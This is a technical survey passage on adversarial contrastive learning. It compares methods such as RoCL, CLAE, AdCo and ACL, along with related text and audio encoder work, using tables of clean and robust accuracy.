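### The 2020 results on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 and evaluated it with a linear probe under 20-step labelled PGD. They also tested two kinds of perturbation that no model was trained on, one limited in Euclidean length and the other in the sum of its absolute pixel changes. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

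| Training | Clean | Per pixel, 8/255 | Euclidean, 0.25 | Euclidean, 0.5 | Sum, 7.84 | Sum, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.25 | 0.63 | 15.30 | 2.08 | 41.49 | 25.76 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63 | 44.50 | 72.26 | 59.26 | 66.74 | 55.74 |
| TRADES | 77.03 | 48.01 | 68.07 | 57.93 | 62.93 | 53.79 |
| RoCL, ordinary probe | 83.71 | 40.27 | 66.39 | 63.82 | 79.21 | 76.17 |
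| RoCL, probe trained on attacked images | 80.43 | 47.69 | 68.30 | 66.19 | 77.31 | 75.05 |

SimCLR alone gives almost no protection. RoCL comes within about four points of supervised adversarial training under the attack used in training, and its clean accuracy is two points higher. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered RoCL's robust accuracy slightly, from 40.27% to 39.74%. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, so 40.27% is an upper estimate of RoCL's robustness.

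On the unfamiliar attacks, RoCL beat both supervised methods except at the smaller Euclidean budget, where it trailed them. Kim and colleagues took its lead as a sign that keeping an image's identity stable is a more fundamental defence than resisting one type of attack. Alternatively, the attacks on RoCL may have been too weak. Doubling the Euclidean budget lowered supervised adversarial training's accuracy by 13 points and RoCL's by less than three, and an attack that does so little extra damage with twice the budget may be missing the harmful perturbations. RoCL also kept 77.35% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, another standard gradient method, nearly twice its accuracy under PGD. As Kim and colleagues ran it, the Carlini-Wagner attack was clearly much weaker than PGD, so the gains on unfamiliar attacks need confirmation from stronger tests.

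The same experiments offer evidence on how well a label-free attack can replace a labelled one. Kim and colleagues built perturbations on RoCL and fed them to a network trained with supervised adversarial training. The network's accuracy was 69.83% on perturbations from labelled PGD and 47.25% on those from the instance-wise attack, so the attack without labels appeared to do far more harm. But accuracy under the instance-wise attack was still 47.42% when the budget doubled to 16/255. Something other than the perturbation probably lowered both instance-wise scores, perhaps the random cropping and recolouring from which the attack starts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that instance-wise attacks transfer to classifiers.

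### Robust linear evaluation

An ordinary linear probe is trained only on clean images, whereas supervised adversarial training trains every layer on attacked ones. To remove this difference, Kim and colleagues proposed robust linear evaluation, which keeps the encoder frozen and adversarially trains only the linear layer, using labels. On ResNet-18 this raised robust accuracy from 40.27% to 47.69% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Because the encoder was the same in both cases, the gain in robustness came from how the linear layer weighted its outputs. A probe trained on clean images may rely on features that help classify those images but change easily under attack, and a probe trained on attacked images learns to give them less weight.

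With the robust probe, RoCL scores higher than supervised adversarial training on ResNet-18 (47.69% against 44.50%). On the larger ResNet-50, RoCL scores 45.33%, below both supervised adversarial training (46.76%) and TRADES (53.49%). On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, RoCL with the robust probe scores 26.27%, against 20.09% for supervised adversarial training. The 2020 evidence therefore supports rough parity with the basic supervised method, but it does not show that labels are unnecessary.

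Supervised adversarial training of the whole ResNet-18 after RoCL pretraining gave 40.77% robust accuracy, no better than the frozen encoder and worse than the same training from scratch. Keeping the contrastive loss during this stage raised robust accuracy to 49.66%, with 91.34% clean accuracy. This clean accuracy is surprisingly high for a robust network, and the same method reached only 84.67% on ResNet-50.

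Kim and colleagues also tried averaging the encoder's output over 30 randomly altered copies of the test image, which improved clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Accuracy was 33.24% against an attack that averages its gradient over the same random alterations. Without averaging, RoCL reached 40.27% against ordinary PGD.

### Reusing the encoder on other images

If robustness is a property of the encoder, some of it should transfer to a new task. Kim and colleagues trained an encoder with RoCL on one CIFAR dataset, froze it, and trained a linear layer on the other. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, RoCL reached 45.84% accuracy on clean images and 15.33% under attack, compared with 41.59% and 11.63% for an earlier supervised method that used a larger network. Its lead was smaller from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, where it reached 73.93% and 18.62%, compared with 72.05% and 17.70%.

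RoCL transfers better than the supervised encoder in both directions, but it still loses a lot of accuracy under attack when moved to another dataset. On CIFAR-10, an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 itself had 40.27% accuracy under attack, more than twice that of the encoder trained on CIFAR-100. Both datasets contain small photographs of the same size and similar style, so an encoder's publisher could expect larger losses on images that differ more.

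### Does the attack need the other images?

Kim and colleagues tested whether the contrastive loss is the right loss to attack by replacing it with three simpler measures of the distance to the target view. They kept the contrastive loss for training in every case. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

| Loss that the attack raises | Clean | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
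| Contrastive | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 |
| Squared error | 88.35 | 40.12 | 7.88 |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40 | 21.05 | 1.65 |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49 | 9.30 | 0.06 |

They concluded that the contrastive loss was the most effective. At the training budget, it leads squared error by only 0.15 points, or 15 of the 10,000 test images, and its clean accuracy is more than four points lower. The contrastive attack has a visible advantage only at 16/255. Based on these numbers alone, most users would pick squared error.

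The near-tie suggests that an attack can produce good training examples without using any other image, as long as the training loss still contains negatives. The success of Petrov and Kwiatkowska's untargeted attack and Nguyen and colleagues' KL attack is consistent with this. Negatives may help the attack less than the circle example suggests because about one in ten negatives in a random CIFAR-10 batch has the same class as the attacked image, and the attack probably uses part of its budget to make the image resemble those.

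The failure of cosine similarity is harder to explain. For vectors of length one, $\|a - b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a, b)$, so squared error and cosine similarity would lead to the same attack steps. The gap of 31 points must come either from the length of the vectors, which cosine similarity ignores, or from how the runs were set up. A weak attack should have left clean accuracy near SimCLR's 91%, but it fell to 73%, so the result seems more likely to reflect a problem in training than a flaw in cosine similarity itself.

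### Text encoders

An attack on text cannot simply follow a gradient, because a word can only be replaced with another word, not changed by a tiny amount like a pixel. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong et al., 2021) adapts the instance-wise attack to BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. The attack computes the direction in which the sentence's vector must move to raise its contrastive loss, then chooses the word with the largest gradient. BERT generates possible replacements, and a filter removes those whose word vectors differ too much from the original's. The attack keeps the replacement that moves the sentence's vector farthest in the chosen direction, then repeats the process for the next word. The negatives stay fixed because they come from a MoCo queue.

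After this pre-training, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on clean labelled text and measured how often word-substitution attacks changed a correct answer. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, their own attack succeeded 98.7% of the time without the pre-training and 84.2% with it. The rate was 93.3% after contrastive pre-training on back-translated sentences, which involves no attack, so the adversarial word choices account for much of the gain. The success rate of TextFooler, an attack not used in training, fell from 99.0% to 87.8%. Accuracy on clean text changed by no more than 0.1 points on any of four datasets.

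Most attacks still succeeded, so robustness on text remains well below that on images. On AG's News, a set of news articles in four topics, supervised adversarial training cut the attack success rate from 86.2% to 20.7%, while label-free pre-training alone lowered it only to 76.5%. Combining them gave 18.7%. One possible reason for the gap with images is that fine-tuning on clean text undid some of the robustness, whereas RoCL's encoder stayed frozen. Pre-training also helped less on IMDB when it used encyclopaedia entries instead of film reviews, with a success rate of 92.3%.

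Perturbing word vectors directly avoids the search over words. In *RobustSentEmbed*, Rafiei Asl, Panzade and colleagues (2024) apply gradient steps to these vectors to raise the contrastive loss, then train with RoCL's two loss terms and a third that detects replaced words. Across seven tasks, BERTAttack, which swaps actual words, succeeded on average 38.81% of the time against RobustSentEmbed and 75.51% of the time against SimCSE, a contrastive sentence encoder without adversarial training. Scores on sentence similarity improved slightly. The perturbed vectors do not correspond to real sentences, so the evidence that the method protects against real word substitutions is purely experimental. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB against undefended models was 99% in one study and 75% in the other, so the two groups' success rates are not comparable.

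A deeper problem with word substitutions is that they can change what a sentence means. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, cite a finding that 56.5% of one method's attacks did so. An encoder that learns to ignore such changes learns to confuse sentences with different meanings. Their method, LEAF, therefore changes single characters and forbids edits that create a new English word. It trains the text half of CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and captions in a shared space. For each sentence, LEAF tries a space character at 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the representation farthest from the original encoder's, and then tries 50 random characters there. This is an instance-wise distance attack that uses no negatives.

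With an already robust image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy on AG's News from 44.5% to 63.2% when one character was changed, while clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. Training with random edits alone produced 9.9 points of the gain, more than half. Random noise barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' image classifier, but a random edit is much closer to the worst case when only one character can change.

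*CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to a frozen BERT and trains that network with a contrastive loss on sentences edited only at random, by replacing, masking or deleting words. Its tests also use random edits, so they measure stability under ordinary variation in wording and give little evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst edit.

In retrieval, the encoder's contrastive loss often uses human judgements of which passage answers a query. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) take a single PGD step on the word vectors of the query and all its passages to raise this loss. Unlike RoCL, their method takes its positives from labels and perturbs the negatives as well. They found that training against one type of attack often fails to protect against another, and that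 combining gradient perturbations, word swaps and inserted text worked better than using a single method.

### Audio encoders

Recent audio work has focused on attacks. *SoundBreak* (2026) includes an attack that lowers the cosine similarity between an audio encoder's clean and altered outputs, so that the error spreads through the language model that receives them. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) learn one perturbation that works across recordings and speakers and steers the model towards an output the attacker chooses. As in an impersonation attack on images, the attacker needs access only to the encoder. Both are representation attacks that do not use a contrastive loss.

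## Batch attacks on the contrastive loss

RoCL's attack ignores how a change to one image affects the losses in which that image is a negative. A batch attack accounts for these effects by perturbing all the images together to raise the sum of their losses. Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) built their method, CLAE, on this idea in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*. They wanted better features for ordinary images, and they state that robustness to attacks was not the goal.

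### Other images as classifier weights

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax layer with one weight vector $w_k$ for each class. For an input with representation $z$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$P(i \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot z)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot z)}$$

and the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct class. CLAE's contrastive loss has the same shape. Each of the $B$ images in a batch has two views. If $z_i$ is the representation of the first view of image $i$ and $z'_i$ that of the second, the loss is

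$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z'_i / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} \exp(z_i \cdot z'_k / \tau)}$$

Setting $w_k = z'_k / \tau$ turns one formula into the other. Each image is then its own class, and the second views supply the classifier's weights.

Ho and Vasconcelos started from the choice of augmentations. SimCLR picks crops and colours at random, and they wanted the ones that make the loss highest. Searching through crops and colours is hard, so they keep the first view $x_k$ and use a perturbed copy of it, $x_k + \delta_k$, as the second. The attack looks for the perturbations that solve

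$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_B} \; \sum_{i=1}^{B} L_i \quad \text{with} \quad z'_k = f(x_k + \delta_k)$$

with every $\delta_k$ inside the budget. An attack on a classifier changes the input and leaves the weights alone, but this one changes the weights. Each $\delta_k$ affects the numerator of image $k$'s own loss and the denominator of every loss in the batch. Raising the sum therefore makes the perturbed copy a worse match for its own image and a better match for the others. A negative that is easy to confuse with the image in question is known as a hard negative. Other methods search the data for hard negatives, while CLAE makes them.

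Differentiating the summed loss with respect to one perturbed representation separates the two effects:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z'_k} \sum_i L_i = \frac{1}{\tau} \left( -(1 - p_{kk}) \, z_k + \sum_{i \neq k} p_{ik} \, z_i \right)$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the softmax probability that view $i$ belongs to image $k$. The first term pushes the copy away from its own image, and the second pulls it towards the other images, most strongly those the encoder already confuses with it.

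### One step for the whole batch

CLAE takes a single FGSM step:

$$x_k^{r} = x_k + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_{x_k} \sum_{i} L_i \right)$$

The gradient passes only through the weights $z'_k$, and the first views stay fixed. Each copy starts identical to its original, where a distance attack would have no gradient. CLAE needs no random start because the second term of the derivative is not zero there. If all representations have length one, the first term has no effect at this point because it points along the vector and so does not turn it. The other images alone then determine the direction of the step. The copy becomes a harder positive only as a side effect, because any turn moves it away from its own image.

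The training loss has two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i L_i(\text{second random views}) + \alpha \sum_i L_i(\text{attacked copies})$$

The first part is ordinary contrastive learning. In the second, the attacked copies supply the weights, so each first view has to match its own attacked copy among those of all the images. Ho and Vasconcelos set $\alpha = 1$ and used dual batch normalisation, which keeps separate statistics for clean and attacked images. The attack adds one forward and one backward pass to each training step.

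Qi and Shah point out that CLAE pairs a view with a perturbed copy of itself, so both have the same crop and colours. RoCL became less robust when Kim and colleagues paired its attacked views this way, which gives some reason to doubt that CLAE's training loss would be a good choice for robustness.

### The three images again

The three images on the unit circle, at 0, 60 and 180 degrees with a temperature of 0.5, illustrate the effect of summing the losses over the batch. Each image's first view stays fixed, while its attacked copy starts at the same point and the attack can rotate it around the circle. The table gives each image's loss and the total.

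| Attacked copies | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None turned | 0.327 | 0.349 | 0.066 | 0.741 |
| Image 1, 10 degrees towards image 2 | 0.335 | 0.431 | 0.066 | 0.833 |
| Image 1, 10 degrees away from image 2 | 0.335 | 0.276 | 0.066 | 0.678 |
| Images 1 and 2, 10 degrees towards each other | 0.421 | 0.442 | 0.055 | 0.918 |

Turning image 1's copy towards image 2 raises the sum by 0.09, nearly all of it from image 2's loss. Image 1's own loss rises by less than 0.01, and by exactly as much when the copy turns the other way, which lowers the sum. An attack that used only image 1's own loss therefore could not determine which direction raises the sum. RoCL does not have this problem because it attacks the view whose loss it computes, and that loss already contains the view's similarity to every negative.

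Turning both copies towards each other brings the summed loss to 0.918. Image 3's loss falls slightly because image 2's copy has moved away from image 3. An attack on the sum will lower one image's loss if doing so raises the total for the other images by more, which an instance-wise attack never does.

Coordination between the perturbations matters very little here. Turning image 2's copy alone would raise the sum by 0.081, so the two separate rises add up to about 0.173, while turning both copies together raises it by 0.176. Almost all of the batch attack's advantage over an attack on each copy's own loss comes from including the other images' losses when choosing each copy's direction. Coordination would take several steps, because a one-step attack computes every gradient while all the copies are still clean.

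### Gains on clean images

Ho and Vasconcelos added CLAE to three contrastive methods: the plain loss above, an earlier method called UEL, and SimCLR. They trained a ResNet-18 with $\epsilon = 0.03$, which is close to 8/255, and measured clean accuracy with a linear probe. The table gives this accuracy in per cent, without and with CLAE. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 classes.

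| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 79.65 → 79.94 | 51.82 → 52.04 | 31.71 → 32.82 |
| UEL | 80.63 → 80.94 | 52.99 → 54.27 | 32.32 → 33.72 |
| SimCLR | 83.27 → 83.32 | 53.79 → 55.52 | 40.11 → 41.62 |

CLAE improved every result, but not always by a meaningful amount. SimCLR gained 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, while repeated runs varied by about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it gained more than 1.5 points, well outside that variation. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, the encoder with CLAE also beat plain SimCLR on seven of eight other image datasets and tied on the eighth, although some margins were under a point.

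Ho and Vasconcelos also varied the batch size and the network on CIFAR-100, with SimCLR as the base method.

| Network and batch size | SimCLR | With CLAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 64 | 51.39 | 54.00 | 2.61 |
| ResNet-18, 128 | 53.11 | 55.26 | 2.15 |
| ResNet-18, 256 | 53.79 | 55.51 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50, 64 | 52.04 | 57.71 | 5.67 |
| ResNet-101, 64 | 52.28 | 59.02 | 6.74 |

The gain shrinks as the batch grows, probably because a large random batch already contains some images that resemble each other, so manufactured hard negatives add less. The gain grows with network size. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-101 improved SimCLR by less than one point without CLAE and by five points with it. Ho and Vasconcelos attribute this to larger networks having the capacity to learn from harder examples.

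The size of the attack hardly mattered. Linear accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 54.66% at a budget of 0.01, 55.51% at 0.03 and 55.27% at 0.1, against 53.79% without an attack. In supervised adversarial training, a budget of 0.1 would be very large and would greatly reduce clean accuracy. Ho and Vasconcelos suggest that the separate normalisation statistics absorb the difference. A stronger attack did not help either, as PGD gave slightly lower clean accuracy than FGSM. The perturbation seems to work here as another form of data augmentation, and it does not have to be near the worst case.

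Part of CLAE's advantage may be faster learning in short runs. SimCLR with a ResNet-18 reached 83.27% on CIFAR-10 in Ho and Vasconcelos's experiments, but about 91% in Kim and colleagues' experiments and in *Adversarial Examples Can Be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, by Hsu, Chen and colleagues. When Hsu and colleagues ran CLAE, it lowered accuracy. Ho and Vasconcelos found that CLAE after 300 epochs was close to SimCLR after 400, though CLAE was still ahead in their longest runs. Nobody has shown that the larger gains on CIFAR-100 hold against a fully trained baseline.

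Hsu and colleagues also tried the reverse of an attack, searching for altered images that differ as much as possible from the original while having a contrastive loss no higher than the original's. Retraining SimCLR with these images as extra data raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.58 points over the stronger baseline. This suggests that adversarial examples need not raise the loss to improve clean features.

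### Did anyone measure its robustness?

Neither the CLAE paper nor its supplement reports the accuracy of a CLAE-trained encoder under attack. Qi and Shah nonetheless describe CLAE as one of the methods developed for robustness. Their results table lists 76.70% for it on CIFAR-10 under "robust linear" evaluation and leaves the robust accuracy blank. In the CLAE paper, however, that figure is the clean accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar representations.

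*Revisiting Contrastive Learning through the Lens of Neighborhood Component Analysis* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing CLAE's robustness. Ko and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.002 to attack encoders trained with several contrastive losses, including CLAE's. They judged the existing methods insufficient. Their own loss, which combines an adversarial term with further positives, beat those methods by 4 to 16 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and by 3 to 17 on CIFAR-10. However, FGSM is a weak attack, and 0.002 is about one-sixteenth of the usual budget of 8/255. How an encoder trained with the original CLAE would do under PGD at 8/255 remains unknown, and its gains in clean accuracy don't indicate the answer.

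### Why the attack is weaker than a supervised one

Ho and Vasconcelos fed CLAE's perturbed images to a classifier built on the encoder. The images raised its loss more than random noise of the same size did, but reduced its accuracy by only 20%. A supervised attack typically reduces an undefended network's accuracy far more. The normalisation statistics of clean and attacked images also differed less than other researchers had found in supervised training.

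They attribute both findings to the classifier weights. In supervised learning, the weight vector for "cat" changes slowly, so an attack pushes an image in much the same direction from one step to the next. In CLAE, the weights are the images in the batch, and each new batch replaces them all. The direction is therefore partly arbitrary, and the same photograph may be pushed towards a truck in one epoch and a frog in the next.

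This is plausible, but two other causes could produce the same result. CLAE's attack takes one step, and it is a transfer attack from one loss to another because it never uses the classifier it is supposed to fool. Ho and Vasconcelos did not run an attack on the contrastive loss with fixed negatives and the same number of steps, which would separate the explanations.

*Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference points from the whole dataset instead of one batch. The method starts with a trained encoder. At the beginning of each epoch, it computes the representation of every image, groups the representations with k-means, and uses the cluster centres to guide adversarial training. The centres stay fixed throughout the epoch, which removes one source of the arbitrariness.

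### Negatives kept in a memory

An attack can also make negatives harder without touching any pixels, by moving the vectors in MoCo's queue directly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AdCo*, treat all 65,536 stored negatives as trainable parameters. The encoder takes a step to lower the contrastive loss, the negatives take a step to raise it, and the two alternate. For a stored negative $n_k$ and a batch of $N$ images with representations $q_i$, the update is

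$$n_k \leftarrow n_k + \frac{\eta}{N\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(n_k \mid q_i) \, q_i$$

followed by rescaling $n_k$ to length one. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p(n_k \mid q_i)$ is the softmax probability of mistaking image $i$ for the negative. Up to a constant factor, this is the second term of CLAE's derivative. Both methods pull a negative towards the images most easily confused with it. CLAE has to carry that pull back through the encoder to the pixels and stop at the budget, while AdCo applies it to the vector itself, which can move anywhere on the unit sphere and need not correspond to any image.

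The memory also addresses the problem of changing weights, since the negatives persist from one batch to the next. MoCo with a batch of 256 replaces 0.4% of its queue at each step, so most of the stored vectors are out of date, whereas AdCo updates all of its negatives. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.02 to update the negatives and 0.12 to update the encoder. At 0.02, an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity multiplies an image's exponential term by about 150, so each negative moves mainly toward the few images closest to it.

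AdCo reached 68.6% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 after 200 epochs and 72.8% after 800, against 67.5% and 71.1% for MoCo v2. AdCo used 2.26 GPU-hours per epoch, compared with 2.12 for MoCo v2. An attack on pixels would take much more compute, and Qi and Shah suggest that this is why researchers had mostly tested pixel attacks on small images, such as those in CIFAR.

AdCo does not train the encoder on altered images, so there is no reason to expect the encoder to resist pixel attacks. The evidence that AdCo improves features on clean images is stronger than the evidence for CLAE, because AdCo's gains are on full ImageNet against a competitive baseline.

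The same survey describes two related methods that help show which parts of the idea are safe. One of them, implicit feature modification (IFM), changes the vectors for one image at a time and keeps no memory. With $z$ the image's representation, it replaces each negative by $z_{neg} + \epsilon z$ and the positive by $z_{pos} - \epsilon z$. If $z$ has length one, this adds $\epsilon$ to the similarity with every negative and subtracts $\epsilon$ from the similarity with the positive. IFM therefore requires a wider margin between the positive and the negatives, but it does not favour the hardest negatives any more than the ordinary loss does.

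CaCo also stores positives in the memory. Making these positives adversarial by pushing them away from the images they should match drove accuracy on downstream tasks close to zero. Qi and Shah explain that shared positives drift steadily away from every image until they no longer represent anything. CaCo instead moves its positives closer to the images, and reached 75.4% accuracy on ImageNet after 800 epochs. CLAE can use adversarial positives without this failure because the perturbation budget keeps each copy near its original and training discards the copy after one step.

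### What a batch attack depends on

Attacking a whole batch at once, as Petrov and Kwiatkowska define it, does not guarantee that the images affect one another's perturbations. If each image's loss $L_k$ depends only on image $k$, the gradient of the summed loss with respect to that image is the gradient of $L_k$ alone, so FGSM and PGD find the same perturbations as an instance-wise attack.

A batch attack differs in substance from an instance-wise attack only when the images of a batch serve as each other's negatives, as in SimCLR, CLAE and AdvCL. The two are essentially the same for the distance attacks and for the losses of BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negatives. They are also essentially the same for MoCo when the attack perturbs the views that pass through the main encoder, because the queued negatives stay fixed. In these cases, batch normalisation still links the images weakly if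 it computes its statistics from the attacked batch.

The result of a batch attack depends on which images are in the batch. With two images, each copy has only one other image to move towards, even if the two are very different. With 256 images, each copy has 255 candidates, and the softmax weights concentrate on the most similar ones. Those are the most useful hard negatives if they belong to other classes.

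Often they do not, because a random batch also contains false negatives, which share the image's class. These are likely to be among the most similar images, so they get disproportionate weight. If images 1 and 2 on the circle were both dogs, the attack would turn their copies towards each other and training would push the two dogs apart. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and so about a tenth as many false negatives. CLAE's gain with SimCLR was 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the explanation, although the two datasets differ in other ways and Ho and Vasconcelos did not test it.

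## Training on clean and attacked images together

Once an attack has perturbed some views, the designer of the training loss must choose which views the encoder should match. RoCL adds the attacked view as an extra positive, and CLAE matches each clean view with its own attacked copy. In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared three other pairings on the same network and test, and called the method Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL).

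### Three ways to pair the views

All three designs start from SimCLR's two random views and use PGD to raise the NT-Xent loss.

- The two-sided design attacks both views and trains the encoder to match them with each other. No clean image enters training.
- The one-sided design attacks one view and trains the encoder to match it with the other, clean view.
- The dual-stream design uses two pairs. The encoder matches clean views with clean views, and attacked views with attacked views.

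One training step of the dual-stream design runs as follows:

1. Alter every image in the batch at random in two ways, giving the views $x_i$ and $x_j$.
2. Run five PGD steps on both views together to find perturbations $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ that raise NT-Xent.
3. Compute NT-Xent on the clean pair, using one set of normalisation layers.
4. Compute NT-Xent on the attacked pair, using a second set of normalisation layers.
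5. Add the two losses and update all the weights.

The loss is

$$\ell_{NT}(x_i, x_j; \theta, \theta_{bn}) + \alpha \, \ell_{NT}(x_i + \delta_i, x_j + \delta_j; \theta, \theta_{bn}^{adv})$$

with $\alpha = 1$. Here $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, and $\theta_{bn}$ and $\theta_{bn}^{adv}$ for the two sets of normalisation layers. No term compares a clean view with an attacked one, so the two pairs affect each other only through $\theta$.

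### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels for 1,000 epochs. They then trained the whole network on attacked images with labels, using the TRADES loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD as the attack.

| Pre-training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| ACL, two-sided | 78.68 | 50.12 |
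| ACL, one-sided | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| ACL, dual-stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |

The robust accuracies are within 3.5 points of one another because every network finished with supervised adversarial training, which supplies most of the robustness. The dual-stream encoder reached 47.38% robust accuracy after one epoch of fine-tuning, while a network without pre-training needed 74 more epochs to match it. Pre-training therefore reduces labelled training but not total computation, since it took 1,000 epochs.

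The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where dual-stream pre-training raised clean accuracy from 49.12% to 56.77% and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33%. On CIFAR-10 with a bigger network, a Wide ResNet, dual-stream pre-training added only 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy.

The two-sided design did about two points worse than the one-sided design on both measures, and its clean accuracy was lower than with no pre-training at all. One reason is that its task is harder. If the budget lets an attack turn a representation by 10 degrees, attacking one view lowers the pair's cosine similarity from 1 to 0.985. Attacking both views can separate them by 20 degrees and lower the similarity to 0.940, a drop about four times as large. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poorer features to this worst-case matching.

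The dual-stream loss adds a clean pair to the two-sided loss, and clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher and robust accuracy 2.7 points higher than with the two-sided loss alone. This suggests the lack of clean images matters more than the difficulty of the attacked pair. Matching two attacked views seems to do little harm when the encoder also trains on clean images. The one-sided design instead pairs each attacked view with a clean one.

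The ranking of the one-sided and dual-stream designs is less certain. Their robust accuracy differs by 0.71 points, or 71 of the 10,000 test images, and Jiang and colleagues report only one figure for each design.

### One per cent of the labels

Pre-training helps far more when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues pre-trained an encoder on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels, then fine-tuned it on the few labelled images and used it to guess labels for the rest. They then returned to the pre-trained encoder and adversarially trained it on all the images, using the guessed labels where true ones were missing. They compared dual-stream ACL with Selfie, an earlier pretext task, and with UAT++, the combined method of Uesato and colleagues, which has no pre-training. All figures are in per cent.

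| Method | Clean, 10% of labels | Robust, 10% of labels | Clean, 1% of labels | Robust, 1% of labels | Correct guessed labels, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 70.79 | 50.43 | 41.88 | 30.46 | 37.67 |
| Selfie | 72.16 | 50.37 | 53.54 | 37.75 | 46.75 |
| ACL | 76.66 | 51.09 | 75.66 | 50.67 | 86.73 |

With 1% of the labels, or 500 images, ACL lost one point of clean accuracy and less than half a point of robust accuracy compared with 10%. The other two methods lost between 12 and 29 points. The last column largely accounts for the difference. Contrastive pre-training had already grouped the images so well that 500 labels were enough to label the groups, so adversarial training then used mostly correct labels. ACL's advantage here probably comes more from its contrastive part than from its attacks, although Jiang and colleagues did not run plain SimCLR through the same procedure.

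Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, repeated the 1% experiment and got nearly the same result under PGD (74.76% clean, 50.46% robust), though AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy by about five points. The unlabelled images all came from the same ten classes as the labelled ones, a favourable case.

### Dual batch normalisation

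The one-sided and dual-stream designs both need separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. A batch normalisation layer adjusts each channel of the network's internal values:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are computed from the current batch during training, and are running averages of the training values at test time. The scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ are learned. Dual batch normalisation keeps two copies of all four.

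The technique comes from supervised learning, where *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced a second set of layers for attacked images to raise accuracy on clean ones. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested it for robustness on ImageNet. A ResNet-152 trained on clean and attacked images with shared layers had 20.9% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack, compared with 38.3% with separate layers and 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone. Adding clean images apparently reduced robustness mainly when the layers were shared.

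Xie and Yuille's explanation is that clean and attacked images have different statistics, and the average fits neither. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. An equal mixture has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.66. Normalising with these values gives clean images a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and attacked images a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Later layers therefore receive inputs on two different scales, neither with the intended mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and the mismatch can recur at every layer.

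In ACL, sharing the layers sharply lowered accuracy after fine-tuning. The one-sided design fell from 80.82% clean and 52.11% robust accuracy to 75.15% and 35.60%, and the dual-stream design fell from 82.19% and 52.82% to 73.15% and 40.10%. With shared layers, both designs did worse than a network with no pre-training.

### Two encoders in one set of weights

After training, the user of a dual-stream encoder must choose which set of normalisation layers to keep. Jiang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on top, once with each set of layers.

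| Normalisation layers | Classifier trained on | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean images | 91.02 | 0.20 |
| Clean | Attacked images | 82.63 | 0.28 |
| Attacked | Clean images | 79.76 | 30.31 |
| Attacked | Attacked images | 74.22 | 44.22 |

The same convolutional weights therefore hold two different encoders. With the clean layers, the network is nearly an ordinary SimCLR encoder. It is accurate on clean images but fails under attack, even when the classifier is trained on attacked images. With the attacked layers, it loses 11 points of clean accuracy but gains robustness. This split is possible because the loss does not require a clean view to match an attacked one.

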